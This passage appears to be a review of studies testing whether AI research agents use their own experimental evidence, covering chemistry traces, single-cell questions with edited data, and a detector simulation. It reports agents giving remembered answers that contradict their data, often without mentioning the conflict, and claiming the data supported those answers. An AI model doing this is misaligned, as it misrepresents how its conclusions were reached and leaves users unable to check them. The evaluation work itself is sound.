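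The agent also listed the evidence that it thought supported the ester, beginning with a measured signal at 5.05 that was split into four lines. In simple cases, a signal has one more line than there are hydrogens on the neighbouring carbons, so four lines mean three neighbouring hydrogens, or one methyl group. The corresponding hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six such neighbours and should give seven lines, so this signal was further evidence against the answer.

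In the graph, the simulated spectrum informs a judgment, the judgment contradicts the hypothesis, and no new hypothesis replaces the old one. The researchers call this a contradiction without repair. The agent interpreted the result that mattered most, so that result doesn't count as unused, and the 68% figure would not include this failure unless the agent had also overlooked something else.

### What the 68% figure measures

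One unused result is enough to put a whole trace in the 68%. Suppose that each of $n$ results has the same independent probability $p$ of going unused. The probability that a trace contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 5%, this is 34% for 8 results and 64% for 20. The agent sends an average of 15 to 39 messages per trace, depending on the task, and most of them call a tool. An agent that used about 19 of every 20 results could therefore produce roughly the headline figure. A much worse agent, which overlooked half its results in two-thirds of its runs and none in the rest, could also produce roughly that figure.

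The same arithmetic may explain why the best model has the highest share of traces with unused evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls of the three, so it had more results to overlook. If every model left 5% of results unused, a model that collected 32 results per run would show unused evidence in 81% of traces, and one that collected 8 would show it in 34%. These are close to the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The true counts may differ, but a measure that rises with the number of experiments is a poor way to compare agents.

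Several rules of the annotation also push the figure up. The annotator had to label every tool response as evidence, apparently including lists of files and notices that a file had been saved. It had to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and a missing arrow can make a used result count as unused. It also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, starting 15 messages apart. Traces in the ion task average 39 agent messages, plus the tool responses between them, so a result and the conclusion drawn from it could easily fall in different windows.

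Some evidence may also have been unavailable to the agent. When a history grew too long for the model, the scaffold cut earlier tool responses to 100 characters. An agent can't be blamed for not using a spectrum that the scaffold has deleted, but this would affect only the longest runs.

The isomer run, one of the paper's own examples, shows how much depends on the annotator's reading. The paper reports that the agent never consulted its list of 20 molecules. The trace is less clear, because the agent wrote that it was looking back at the list and would focus on the methyl esters, which included the correct molecule. But the molecule it tried next has 16 carbon atoms, and every molecule on the list has 18, so it can't have come from there. The verdict of unused evidence is defensible, but a different annotator could reasonably have marked the evidence as used.

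The atom simulation is a weaker example. The agent had earlier treated a directory as a file, but it had corrected that mistake before the crash it blamed on the heating rate, because its script now named a file inside the directory. The crash message also reported lost atoms, which happens only after a simulation has found its files and started, so the heating rate was a sensible suspect. The graph shows no revision because the agent changed its script without announcing a new hypothesis.

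*ChemDeduce* (2026), a benchmark in which agents identify an unknown substance through simulated experiments, handles such cases differently. Its LLM judge must not assume that an agent did something it never wrote down, but may treat the choice and timing of an operation as evidence of what the agent was trying to find out. Under this rule, the corrected script could count as a change of mind.

### What the 26% figure measures

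The 26% is a share of all annotated traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent. An agent that guesses right at the start, or builds a surface by a standard recipe, has nothing to revise. Science News wrote that agents used contradictory evidence to change their output "only 26 percent of the time", which could lead readers to think that agents ignored such evidence the other 74% of the time. The 71% of traces in which no hypothesis replaced another also includes traces in which the agent had nothing to revise.

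A fairer figure would divide the revisions by the occasions that called for one. The paper doesn't report this directly, but its table allows a rough estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after a refutation in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23%. Some traces may show both, so between 41% and 64% of traces show at least one. Claude therefore revised at least once in at least 64% of the traces that called for it (41 out of 64). The lower limit is 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-OSS-120B.

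These estimates probably make the agents look better than they were. The annotator could use only what the trace stated, so it could not mark a conflict between a spectrum and a structure that the agent had missed. A chemist reading the same traces would presumably find more contradictions, most of them unrepaired. Still, the estimates suggest that agents often acted on a conflict once they had put it into words. The ester run was not typical of that model.

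The study also has no human baseline. Chemistry students who wrote down every reading and thought would also leave some readings unused and some guesses untested, but nobody has annotated their notes in the same way. In the molecular biology meetings that Dunbar recorded, scientists first blamed the method for most contrary results. An annotator following Corral's rules might have counted many of those discussions as fixed belief.

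### How well people agreed with the annotator

Three experts checked the annotations on 25 traces. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of the items and with the annotator on 95.7%. But Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.067 between the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected from chance:

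$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The two numbers are compatible because the experts marked almost every item as correct. Two people marking items at random in the same proportions would agree about 92% of the time. The researchers therefore also report a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, which is 0.853.

The experts thought the annotator was nearly always right, but they hardly agreed on where it was wrong. A more serious limitation is that they seem to have judged only the labels and arrows the annotator had drawn. Evidence counts as unused when an arrow is missing, so this check gives little information about how many arrows the annotator wrongly left out.

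In a separate exercise that avoids these difficulties, experts read 773 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, with both scaffolds, and labelled the steps themselves. They marked 1,465 steps at which the agent repeated tool calls without taking in new information, and only 176 at which it recognised a dead end and tried something else. They also marked 973 steps with faulty reasoning and 1,433 attempts to validate a result. Only one expert labelled each trace, so we can't tell how far a second would have agreed. But the labels don't depend on missing arrows, and the gap between 1,465 and 176 is large, so they are the best evidence in the study that the agents often failed to learn from what their tools returned.

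### Base model and scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked how much of an agent's success is due to the base model and how much to the scaffold. They first gave each model multiple-choice questions about each task. Some tested knowledge, such as which metal oxide is white and insoluble in water. Others tested reasoning, such as predicting the next change after a salt dissolved to form a green solution and then produced a red precipitate. They used the answers to estimate each model's knowledge ($\theta_K$) and reasoning ability ($\theta_R$) on each task.

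They then fitted a regression that predicts the probability $p$ of success. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\lambda_g\theta_K+\psi_g\theta_R+\gamma_{\text{scaffold}}+\alpha_g+\tau_{\text{task}}$$

where $g$ stands for a type of task at one level of difficulty, so that ability can matter more in some places than in others. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the type and level of task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

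Some of the 41.4% reflects which task the agent faced, although the abstract attributes the figure to the base model. The researchers estimated ability separately for each task, and all three models scored only 14% to 31% on the reasoning questions about spectra. The appendix gives another figure, 45.2%, for knowledge and reasoning together.

The 1.5% figure needs even more careful interpretation because the study compared only two simple scaffolds. It did not test planners, agents that check one another's work, or scaffolds that require the model to compare each result with its hypothesis. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, but the comparison is too narrow to support their conclusion that scaffold engineering cannot repair the failures.

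Even these two scaffolds made a large difference to one model. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% with ReAct and 100% with tool calling when it built surfaces, and 0% with ReAct and 80% with tool calling when it predicted properties. Formatting errors, such as a missing closing tag, affected 41% of its traces and may explain much of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with ReAct on the easier spectroscopy level, scoring 42% compared with 25% with tool calling. None of the eight regressions the researchers compared allows the scaffold's effect to vary by model, so opposite effects like these partly cancel out.

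The results above all concern success. The graphs can't show whether agents overlook less evidence under one scaffold than another, because every annotated trace came from ReAct. But the experts' labels cover both scaffolds, and in them the choice of model made more difference than the choice of scaffold for most kinds of step.

### Replayed traces and repeated trials

If an agent fails because it starts badly, a good start should help. To test this, the researchers inserted part of an earlier run, either successful or failed, into a new agent's history, as if the new agent had taken those steps. They replayed either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. The software carried out each replayed tool call again so that the observations matched the new run, and the agent continued from there.

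In workflow tasks, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate. In structure elucidation and ion identification, those steps helped little or not at all, and success rose sharply only when the agent received nearly the whole run. The researchers see this as a sign that the difficulty lies in the reasoning. A simpler explanation may partly account for it, since the first step in identifying a molecule is usually to request a spectrum, which an agent would have done anyway.

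Agents that inherited almost all of a failed run in these two tasks, ion analysis and identifying a structure from spectra, succeeded at most 12% of the time, compared with 40% or more in property prediction. In ion analysis, the failed run may have left too little sample for the next agent to recover from the failure. But spectra don't run out, so an agent that inherits a wrong structure along with the spectra still has everything it needs to reject that structure. The agents seldom did, which is fairly good evidence that wrong reasoning in the history keeps an agent from correcting a wrong answer.

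The researchers also ran each task 15 times and calculated the probability that an agent would succeed several times in a row. In hypothesis-driven tasks, this probability fell below 10% by the fourth trial. An agent that succeeds half the time would succeed four times in a row only about 6% of the time if the trials were independent. The replayed runs came from tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a long series of successes was already unlikely. The low probability matters to a laboratory that needs the same answer every time, but it isn't evidence of a further fault.

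### Reactions and newer models

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome who did not take part in the study, told Science News that it goes "a little bit beyond the classical idea of benchmark" because it examines the process. He is pessimistic about what language models are doing to human knowledge. Two of the researchers, Jablonka and N. M. Anoop Krishnan, are more optimistic. Krishnan recommends agents for well-defined tasks, but says that an agent facing clear contrary evidence "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". That is too strong as a general statement, given the 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

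The article also says that agents built on reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, have not yet been tested on the benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B does generate such steps, but its many format errors make it a poor representative of reasoning models.

By December 2026, the GPT-4o version in the study was more than two years old and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more than one. Anyone can get the tasks from the project's website, LamaLab's *Corral*, which also offers two more scaffolds, one for planning and one for reflection. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026 or a detailed rebuttal of the study. Newer work on related tasks gives some idea of what a rerun might find.

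Newer models are probably much better at the chemistry. *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in MS/MS Structural Elucidation* (2026), by employees of the company Matterworks, indicates that a frontier model can now work out structures from NMR without help, but still not from tandem mass spectra, which record the fragments of one selected ion. Claude Opus 5 identified 27% of the compounds in the tandem mass spectra test, and nearly all the ones it identified were well cited in the literature. Its accuracy fell from 52% on compounds of a familiar kind to 2% on the rest, so it seems to have been recognizing compounds more than inferring their structures.

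Greater skill doesn't seem to have removed the gap between having evidence and using it. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) tested eleven models in a simulated universe and counted discoveries in units called blocks. On average, agents held the evidence for 5.0 blocks and properly grounded 2.9 of them. Unlike the 68% figure, this is an item-by-item measure.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) counts only cases in which the agent had reason to revise its conclusions. It examined failed runs by general-purpose agents and found 68 in which something in the trace contradicted the agent's error before the failure became apparent. The agent acted on the contrary evidence in 7 of these, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19, much as in the ester case. The sample excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed, so the true rate of correction must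 be higher than 7 in 68.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) suggests a different diagnosis. Its agents investigated a malfunctioning simulated organism and could often restore its behaviour without finding the cause. They correctly interpreted isolated pieces of evidence and reliably revised their hypotheses in response. They could also pick out the decisive observation from a full record if they were told what to expect from each possible cause, but they could not work that out themselves. If the same is true of Corral's agents, they failed to use some results because they didn't know what those results implied, and telling them to pay more attention to evidence would help little.

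Agents can also correct themselves without prompting. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents wrote studies and reviewed each other's work on a shared server. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing them. Most of the studies were about small language models, so an agent could check a claim by running code, which is much easier than working out which molecule would produce a given spectrum.

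## Single-cell biology questions with the evidence removed or reversed

It is often unclear from a trace whether the agent used a result, as in the isomer run. To get around this, in October 2026 Zhang and Li edited the data to remove the evidence for the correct answer or make it support a different one, then reran the same agent to see whether it responded. On 18 questions about single-cell datasets, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models were 95% accurate, but they answered correctly and also responded to both edits in only 41% of cases.

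### The benchmark and its own check for recall

The questions come from BAISBench, which Luo, Jia and colleagues built from 41 published studies (*Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, 2026). GPT-4o turned the studies' conclusions into 193 multiple-choice questions, which a human expert reviewed and revised. The agent receives a short background and a single-cell dataset, a large table with a row for each cell, a column for each gene, and further columns for the cell's type, donor and disease state. It earns one point for a correct answer, or half a point if it picks only some of several correct options and no wrong ones.

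Five graduate-level bioinformaticians each answered a fifth of the questions, and the best agent scored about as well as they did as a group. Luo and colleagues also checked whether agents were recalling the published findings. Agents given no data still scored well above chance. When the researchers instead paired each question with an unrelated dataset and kept the usual instruction to answer from the data, scores fell substantially, and the agents often reported having too little information. Luo and colleagues concluded that the instruction makes agents reason from the data.

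That conclusion goes further than the test allows. An agent with a question about the retina can easily see that a file of gut cells is wrong, but it may still answer from memory when the tissue is right. Agents can also answer many of the benchmark's questions from memory. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, reports that GPT-5 answered 53% of the BAISBench questions without any data, compared with 35% of the HeurekaBench questions.

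### Neutral, withdrawn and reversed data

Zhang and Li needed questions that a single statistic could settle. For the question of which cell type expresses a gene most strongly, for example, the statistic is the gene's mean expression in each type. Only 22 of the 193 questions qualified. Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the published data did not support the benchmark's answer, which left 18 questions from 13 studies.

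They pre-registered the statistic for each question, which means that they committed to it in advance, and then prepared three edited versions of each dataset:

- The neutral version has its cells and genes in a different order and new names for donors and cell barcodes, so the correct answer stays the same.
- The withdrawn version lacks the evidence for the answer. Zhang and Li might delete the gene in question, or delete all the healthy cells when the question compares health with disease.
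- The reversed version supports a different option. They might swap the values of two genes in every cell, or remove cells of the commonest type until another type outnumbers it.

They recomputed the statistic on every file, including the raw counts stored alongside the processed values, and accepted an edit only if the statistic changed as intended. They therefore knew which answer, if any, each version supported.

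An agent can sometimes detect an edit from traces that have nothing to do with biology. During development, one agent discovered a swap by reading a file name left in the header of a compressed file. The datasets also came with precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original pattern. To remove such clues, Zhang and Li passed every file, including the originals, through the same program.

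Zhang and Li tested six agents. Three used the scaffold Claude Code, with Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as base models. Two used OpenAI's Codex CLI, with GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra. The sixth was Biomni, a biomedical agent, running on Sonnet 5. Biomni ran once on each version and the others ran three times. The agents had no web access and got the same prompt whichever version they received. Each had to give an answer, state its confidence and say whether the data supported the answer. Zhang and Li checked all 2,944 runs in the study and found none that had accessed the answers or other runs' files.

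Zhang and Li proved that two agents can produce the same trace and answer on the original data but respond differently when the evidence changes, which is why they needed the edited versions. The same argument applies to their test, since two agents could behave alike on all three edited versions and differ on a fourth. The edited versions are still much better than a single run, because they show directly how the agent responds to at least two relevant changes.

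### One question in sixteen runs

One question asks which marker "was used to identify endothelial cells" in the human hamstring tendon, and offers PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. Each gene's score is its mean expression in endothelial cells minus its mean in all other cells, and PECAM1 scores highest in the original file. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 for the withdrawn version. For the reversed version, they swapped its values with those of PAX7, so that PAX7 had the endothelial pattern.

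All sixteen runs, counting every agent and repetition, answered PECAM1 on the original and neutral data. They did the same after Zhang and Li deleted the gene, including the Opus 5.5 run that noted that it was missing. Only the three Haiku runs said the question could not be answered from the data. On the reversed data, those three and two GPT-5.6-Terra runs switched to PAX7, and the other eleven kept PECAM1.

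The benchmark gives full credit to all sixteen runs in which the data were withdrawn. When the data were reversed, it gives full credit to the eleven runs that kept PECAM1 and none to the five that followed the evidence.

The agents' behavior is partly excusable because the question, read literally, is about what the researchers did. An agent that knows PECAM1 is the standard marker could answer correctly whatever the file contains. Still, BAISBench's questions are meant to test data analysis, and Zhang and Li treat this one that way. A question about which cells express a gene most strongly would be a fairer test.

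### Evidence-grounded accuracy

To summarise such results, Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA). Let $a(E)$ be the agent's answer on the original data, $E_W$ the withdrawn data and $E_R$ the reversed data. The benchmark's key is $c^\star$, and $c'$ is the answer that the reversed data support. An agent "flags" a dataset if it states that the data do not support an answer. Then

$$\text{EGA}=\Pr\Big[a(E)=c^\star\ \wedge\ \big(a(E_W)\neq a(E)\ \vee\ \text{flag}(E_W)\big)\ \wedge\ a(E_R)=c'\Big]$$

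A run counts toward evidence-grounded accuracy only if the agent is right on the original data, changes its answer or flags the problem when the evidence is missing, and switches to the new answer when the evidence is reversed. On the PECAM1 question, accuracy is 16/16 but evidence-grounded accuracy is 3/16, because only the three Haiku runs meet all three conditions. An agent that guessed at random among four options and never flagged anything would score about 5% (1/4 × 3/4 × 1/4).

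The same runs allow Zhang and Li to sort correct answers by the route that probably led to them:

| | Follows the reversed data | Keeps the key on reversed data |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts when the evidence is missing | Derived from the data | Reacts only to missing evidence |
| Gives the same answer, without a flag, when the evidence is missing | Reached by elimination | Recalled |

A few runs fit none of these, because on the reversed data they chose a third option or gave no answer.

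Elimination produces its pattern because deleting a gene removes the evidence for the answer in the key but leaves the evidence against the other options. These names describe patterns of behaviour, as Zhang and Li acknowledge, and nobody observed the agents recalling anything. An agent that read the reversed data carefully and decided that the file must be faulty could also be put in the "recalled" group.

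### What the agents did

After neutral edits to the data, answers matched the originals 98% of the time, the same rate as between two runs on unchanged data. The other edits should have changed the answers, but often did not.

| Agent | Correct on original data | Correct with no data | Flags the withdrawn data | Follows the reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
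| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 28% | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude Code agents averaged 95% with the data and 83% with only the question and background, a difference of 12 percentage points. After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the agents still earned 77% of full credit on the benchmark. They flagged the problem in 35% of those runs, but still gave the original answer in 84% of the flagged runs. When the data were reversed, they followed the evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

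The agents responded to the withdrawn and reversed data more than their answers suggest. Their average stated confidence fell from 90 out of 100 on the original data to 69 on withdrawn data and 77 on reversed data. Their median time also rose, from 30 seconds on the original data to 49 on withdrawn data. Even so, these were quick lookups of about five or six steps, much shorter than the investigations people usually have in mind when they talk about AI scientists.

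Sonnet 5 had perfect accuracy but the lowest evidence-grounded accuracy, while Haiku 4.5 had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy despite being the least accurate agent. The negative correlation between the two measures across the six agents is not statistically significant, so these results don't show that weaker models reason better from data. Some of Haiku's lead also comes from runs in which data was withdrawn and it switched to another answer without saying that anything was missing, which the formula counts as a reaction. Zhang and Li also report a strict version that requires an explicit flag. On that version, every agent scores between 17% and 28%, though the more accurate agents still tend to score lower.

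The 41% average also depends on whether elimination counts as a legitimate use of evidence. About a fifth of the Claude agents' correct answers fit that pattern, and in those cases the agent followed the reversed data. If elimination counts, the average for these agents is about 60%. Evidence-grounded accuracy could not rise much above 60% even if the agents responded perfectly to withdrawn data, because they followed the reversed data only 61% of the time.

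### Hiding the gene names

An agent might fail to follow reversed data because it can't do the analysis, or because it relies more on prior knowledge than on its results. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten of the questions and replaced every gene name in the data, question and options with a meaningless identifier, such as G21386. The statistic still supported the same answers, but an agent could no longer recognise the genes.

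| Three Claude models, ten gene questions | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct on original data | 94% | 91% |
| Follows the reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Benchmark credit on withdrawn data | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy without data fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed, so the agents could do the analysis. Once they had no textbook answer to compare with the reversed evidence, they followed that evidence in nearly every run. The two GPT models also improved, Sol from 53% to 93% and Terra from 53% to 87%.

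The models could still easily answer one question from memory, because they recognised the study from its background and recalled its finding about age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Excluding that question makes little difference, as the Claude models' rate of following the evidence still rises from 54% to 93%.

Results improved less when the data were withdrawn because the agents could still answer by elimination. They checked the three genes they could find, saw that none fitted, and picked the missing one.

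One comparison fits this explanation less well. If agents ignore reversed data because they already know the answer, they should follow the data less often on questions they can answer without it. Instead, they followed it in 62% of runs where their no-data answer was correct and in 57% of the others. Zhang and Li reply that the name-hiding experiment is the more direct test. That seems right, because it holds the questions constant, while the comparison between runs mixes questions that differ in many other ways.

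The experiment is strong evidence that prior knowledge caused much of the failure, but it cannot show that relying on this knowledge was unreasonable. When the gene names are hidden, an agent has no reason to suspect that someone has mislabelled a gene, so hiding them removes good reasons to distrust the data as well as bad ones.

### Synthetic problems with no textbook answer

Zhang and Li also used *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), a set of 129 problems in genetics and medicine. Li and Ho simulated the data, so they know the correct answers, and they avoided well-known textbook examples, so an agent can recall little that would help. One problem asks for the risk that a couple will conceive a child with a recessive disease after one partner has tested negative. The agent has to notice, among other things, that some apparent gene deletions are artefacts and that the tested partners are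 not representative of all potential partners. An answer passes only if every number is within a set tolerance.

By June 2026, the best standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 28.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16.0%. Li and Ho also found that models sometimes notice a warning sign in the data but don't change their analysis. They attribute the improvement in newer models mainly to better decisions about what to do with such signs, since weaker models often noticed them too.

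Zhang and Li chose four of the ten public problems for which they could work out exactly how an edit to the data would change the correct answer. One compares the strength of a DNA loop in patients and healthy controls, so swapping the two groups should reverse the sign of the difference. On the original data, the official grader passed only 42% of Opus 5.5's answers and none of Haiku's. Zhang and Li therefore took the agent's original answer, changed it as the edit should change it, and compared the result with the agent's answer on the reversed data. They call a match transform consistency.

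The Claude agents' answers were consistent in this sense 53% of the time. Two runs on unchanged data agreed 47% of the time, so the agents followed the edits about as well as their run-to-run variability allowed. On the DNA loop problem, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 before the swap and −1.87 after it. The correct values were 2.40 and −2.40, so the grader failed both answers, as it would have failed an agent that ignored the swap.

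Four problems are a small sample, but the result agrees with the name-hiding experiment. When the agents had no remembered answer, they mostly struggled to get the analysis right. The gap that Li and Ho observed may therefore have a different cause from the PECAM1 failures, even though both involve noticing something and not acting on it.

### How graders treat an agent that follows the evidence

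Zhang and Li also tested the graders. They paired runs on reversed data, one that followed the evidence and one that did not, and calculated how often each grader scored the first higher, counting a tie as half. This probability, called the AUC, is 1 if the grader always scores the run that followed the evidence higher and 0.5 if it does so no more often than chance.

The AUC for the benchmark's score was 0.11. It is this low because the benchmark still marks against the original answer key, so it fails any run that follows the reversed data. It is above zero only because some of the other runs chose a third option and also scored zero. In ordinary use nobody reverses the data, so runs would not lose marks for following it unless the key and the data already disagreed.

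In two of the four questions that Zhang and Li dropped, the published data showed that a different gene fitted the question better than the one in the answer key. An agent that carefully followed the data on those two questions would have lost marks on the real benchmark. Of the other two, one had two options tied and the other depended on a gene that was missing from the files.

LLM judges did badly even though they read the analysis as well as the answer. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 the question, the answer key, a shortened trace and the agent's answer, but didn't tell it that they had edited the data. Its AUC was 0.12, and that of a GPT-5.6-Sol judge was 0.10. In one case, they had removed all the deep tooth decay samples from a dataset on that condition. Agents in all three scaffolds pointed out that these samples were missing, then gave the expected answer from general knowledge,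 and the Claude judge gave each of them 7 out of 10.

The judges mostly deferred to the answer key. This is partly understandable, since they were given the key and no reason to doubt it, but a judge that reads the trace is supposed to catch an answer that the analysis doesn't support. The two judges agreed closely with each other, though Zhang and Li did not check either against human graders.

The agents reported that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of the runs that followed the reversed data, but in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer.

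### What the repairs fixed

Adding the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" helped most with withdrawn data. The Claude agents never chose it on the original data, where their accuracy was 97%. They chose it in 57% of runs on withdrawn data, which cut the benchmark's credit for the original answer from 77% to 31%. In one run without the option, Sonnet noted that the gene TMPRSS2 was missing and called its answer a "low-confidence extrapolation". When given the option on the same data, Sonnet chose it. The option had much less effect on reversed data, where credit for the original answer fell only from 30% to 21%, as expected, since reversed data do support an answer.

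The judges improved when Zhang and Li told them that matching the answer key was not enough and that an answer unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low. The AUC rose to 0.83 for the Claude judge and 0.73 for the GPT judge. In the tooth decay case, the Claude judge's scores fell from 7 to 3. When data had been withdrawn, the judges still gave some credit to answers they should have marked down.

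Transform consistency addresses a different problem, in which an agent follows the data on a synthetic task but gives an answer outside the tolerance. It works only when we know exactly how an edit changes the correct answer. Zhang and Li recommend that benchmarks include versions of each question with the evidence withdrawn and with it reversed, offer an "insufficient data" option, and report both accuracy without data and evidence-grounded accuracy alongside the usual score.

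### How far the result can be trusted

The "insufficient data" experiment also addresses much of the objection that multiple choice forced the agents to pick an answer. Once they could decline, more than half of the credit they had received on questions with the data withdrawn disappeared, so that part of the original result reflects the format as much as the agents. The failures on reversed data mostly remained.

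Zhang and Li tested only eighteen questions, and they attribute the small number to limited compute and budget, because they had to build and verify every edit by hand. Resampling the questions gives wide ranges for the share of runs that follow reversed data, such as 30% to 74% for Sonnet and 52% to 91% for Haiku. The questions also don't represent BAISBench as a whole, since they are the ones that a single statistic can decide. A third of them ask for a marker gene, and the Claude agents answered 96% of those without data. We therefore can't assume that evidence-grounded accuracy would be 41% on the whole benchmark, let alone on real research questions.

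Other researchers have seen similar behaviour, but with less precise tests. In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) swapped two cell labels in one dataset and left the measurements unchanged. Many models relabelled their result to match the expected biology or followed the data only partly, though Diks and colleagues don't report how many. *BioStudyBench* (2026) addresses recall by using studies published after the models' training ended, which makes the answers harder to remember, and by running agents with and without the data. It doesn't show whether an agent would follow evidence against something it already believes.

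The most serious objection is that an agent may be right to distrust data that contradict well-established biology. In one case, Zhang and Li moved the expression of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones. Sonnet found the gene about seventy times more active in cones. It judged that the cell labels were right and that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", so it relied on its knowledge of biology and answered "rods". This is a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy, but Sonnet was correct that something was wrong with the column.

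Suppose one dataset in a thousand has a mislabelled column for this gene, and the chance that the textbook is wrong about rods is one in a million. If either error would produce this reading, mislabelling is about a thousand times more likely to be the cause. Sonnet also reported the conflict and gave an explanation that someone could check, which is most of what it takes to resist a contrary result reasonably.

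Zhang and Li accept that treating a surprising measurement as an error can be good practice. They object that the agents did this only where the evidence contradicted the expected answer, and that in most runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict. This silence is a fault because a user can't check an objection the agent never raised.

Zhang and Li also argue that distrust can't be the main explanation, because agents followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). Their results for individual questions weaken this argument. The 67% covers seven questions, and they say that two of them allow a second defensible analysis. On four of the other five, the Claude agents followed the reversed data in every run. On the fifth, where the edit had removed three cell types, they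 never followed it. By contrast, the Claude agents followed the reversed data in every run on only one of the eleven questions where the edit changed a gene's expression.

On three of those four questions, every run without data had given the benchmark's answer, so the agents could already produce that answer without the file, and they changed it when the file contradicted it. Five questions are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the agents were more likely to abandon a remembered answer when the new evidence was biologically plausible.

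## A particle-detector simulation: right result, wrong explanation

In the single-cell tests, agents often gave answers that did not depend on the data. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) describes a different failure. Agents were asked to find a way to tell two kinds of particle apart in a simulated detector. In 7 of 28 runs, they got a sound result but explained it by a mechanism that their own data contradicted.

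### Muons, electrons and the first nanosecond

The simulation models one light sensor of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory, a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole with sensors frozen into it. A neutrino gives off no light, but when it hits the ice it can produce a charged particle that moves faster than light travels in ice. The particle emits a blue glow called Cherenkov light, much as a supersonic aircraft makes a sonic boom. Some neutrinos produce an electron and others a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, so physicists can identify the type of neutrino by working out which particle made the light.

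A muon flies nearly straight and can emit light along more than 200 metres of ice, while an electron quickly sets off a shower of secondary particles only a few metres long. If many sensors catch the light, the muon shows up as a line and the electron as a ball. In a dim event too few sensors respond to show a shape, but *WavePID* (Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the timing of the light at each sensor still helps to tell the two apart. Most of a muon's light comes straight from its track and arrives in a sharp front, whereas the shower's light comes from many secondary particles and arrives over several nanoseconds.

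The measure that captures this difference is the share of photons that arrive within a short window $W$ of the first one. If an event has $N$ photons with arrival times $t_i$, then

$$f_{\text{early}}(W)=\frac{\text{number of photons with } t_i-t_{\text{first}}\le W}{N}$$

In one agent's data for particles passing 10 metres from the sensor, 37% of a muon's photons arrived within the first nanosecond, compared with 17% of an electron's. Dividing by $N$ removes the effect of the event's brightness, which depends on the particle's energy and distance as well as its type.

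The idea goes back to a beam test at Fermilab in which Samani, Mandalia and Argüelles used the pulse shape from a single sensor to separate electrons from pions statistically (*Pulse Shape Particle Identification by a Single Large Hemispherical Photo-Multiplier Tube*, 2019). Eulig then simulated a sensor in ice and found a higher early share for muons at every distance studied (*WaνePID*, 2025). IceCube's plain-language account of the later work, *WavePID* (2026), names Eulig as the study lead, so he knew the answer he was asking the agents to find.

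The one-nanosecond window suits the simulation better than the real detector, whose sensors blur arrival times by about 3 nanoseconds. Abbasi and colleagues use a 14-nanosecond window and combine the early share with two other quantities. On a difficult set of simulated dim events, their method gives an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the existing neural network and 0.5 for chance.

### Why the spread of arrival times is tempting

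A physicist might instead try the spread of arrival times, measured by their standard deviation $\sigma$, because light from a long track should arrive over a longer period than light from a compact shower. In the simulation, muons usually have the larger spread at 20 and 25 metres, but at 10 metres the two particles' spreads are nearly equal, and the order reversed in 10 of 25 runs.

The spread also depends heavily on a few late photons. If thirteen photons arrive together and one arrives 25 nanoseconds later, the standard deviation is about 6.5 nanoseconds, compared with zero without the late photon. When Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each muon event at 10 metres, the average spread fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds, while the early share hardly changed. The late photons come from light that scatters in the ice and from electrons that the muon knocks out of atoms. Therefore,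 the length of the track can't be the main reason for the wide spread.

The early share also has a weakness at 25 metres, where an event yields only about four photons. It reversed the order of the two particles in 11 of 26 runs, while the spread did so in only 5 of 26, so the spread was the steadier measure at that distance.

### Four prompts

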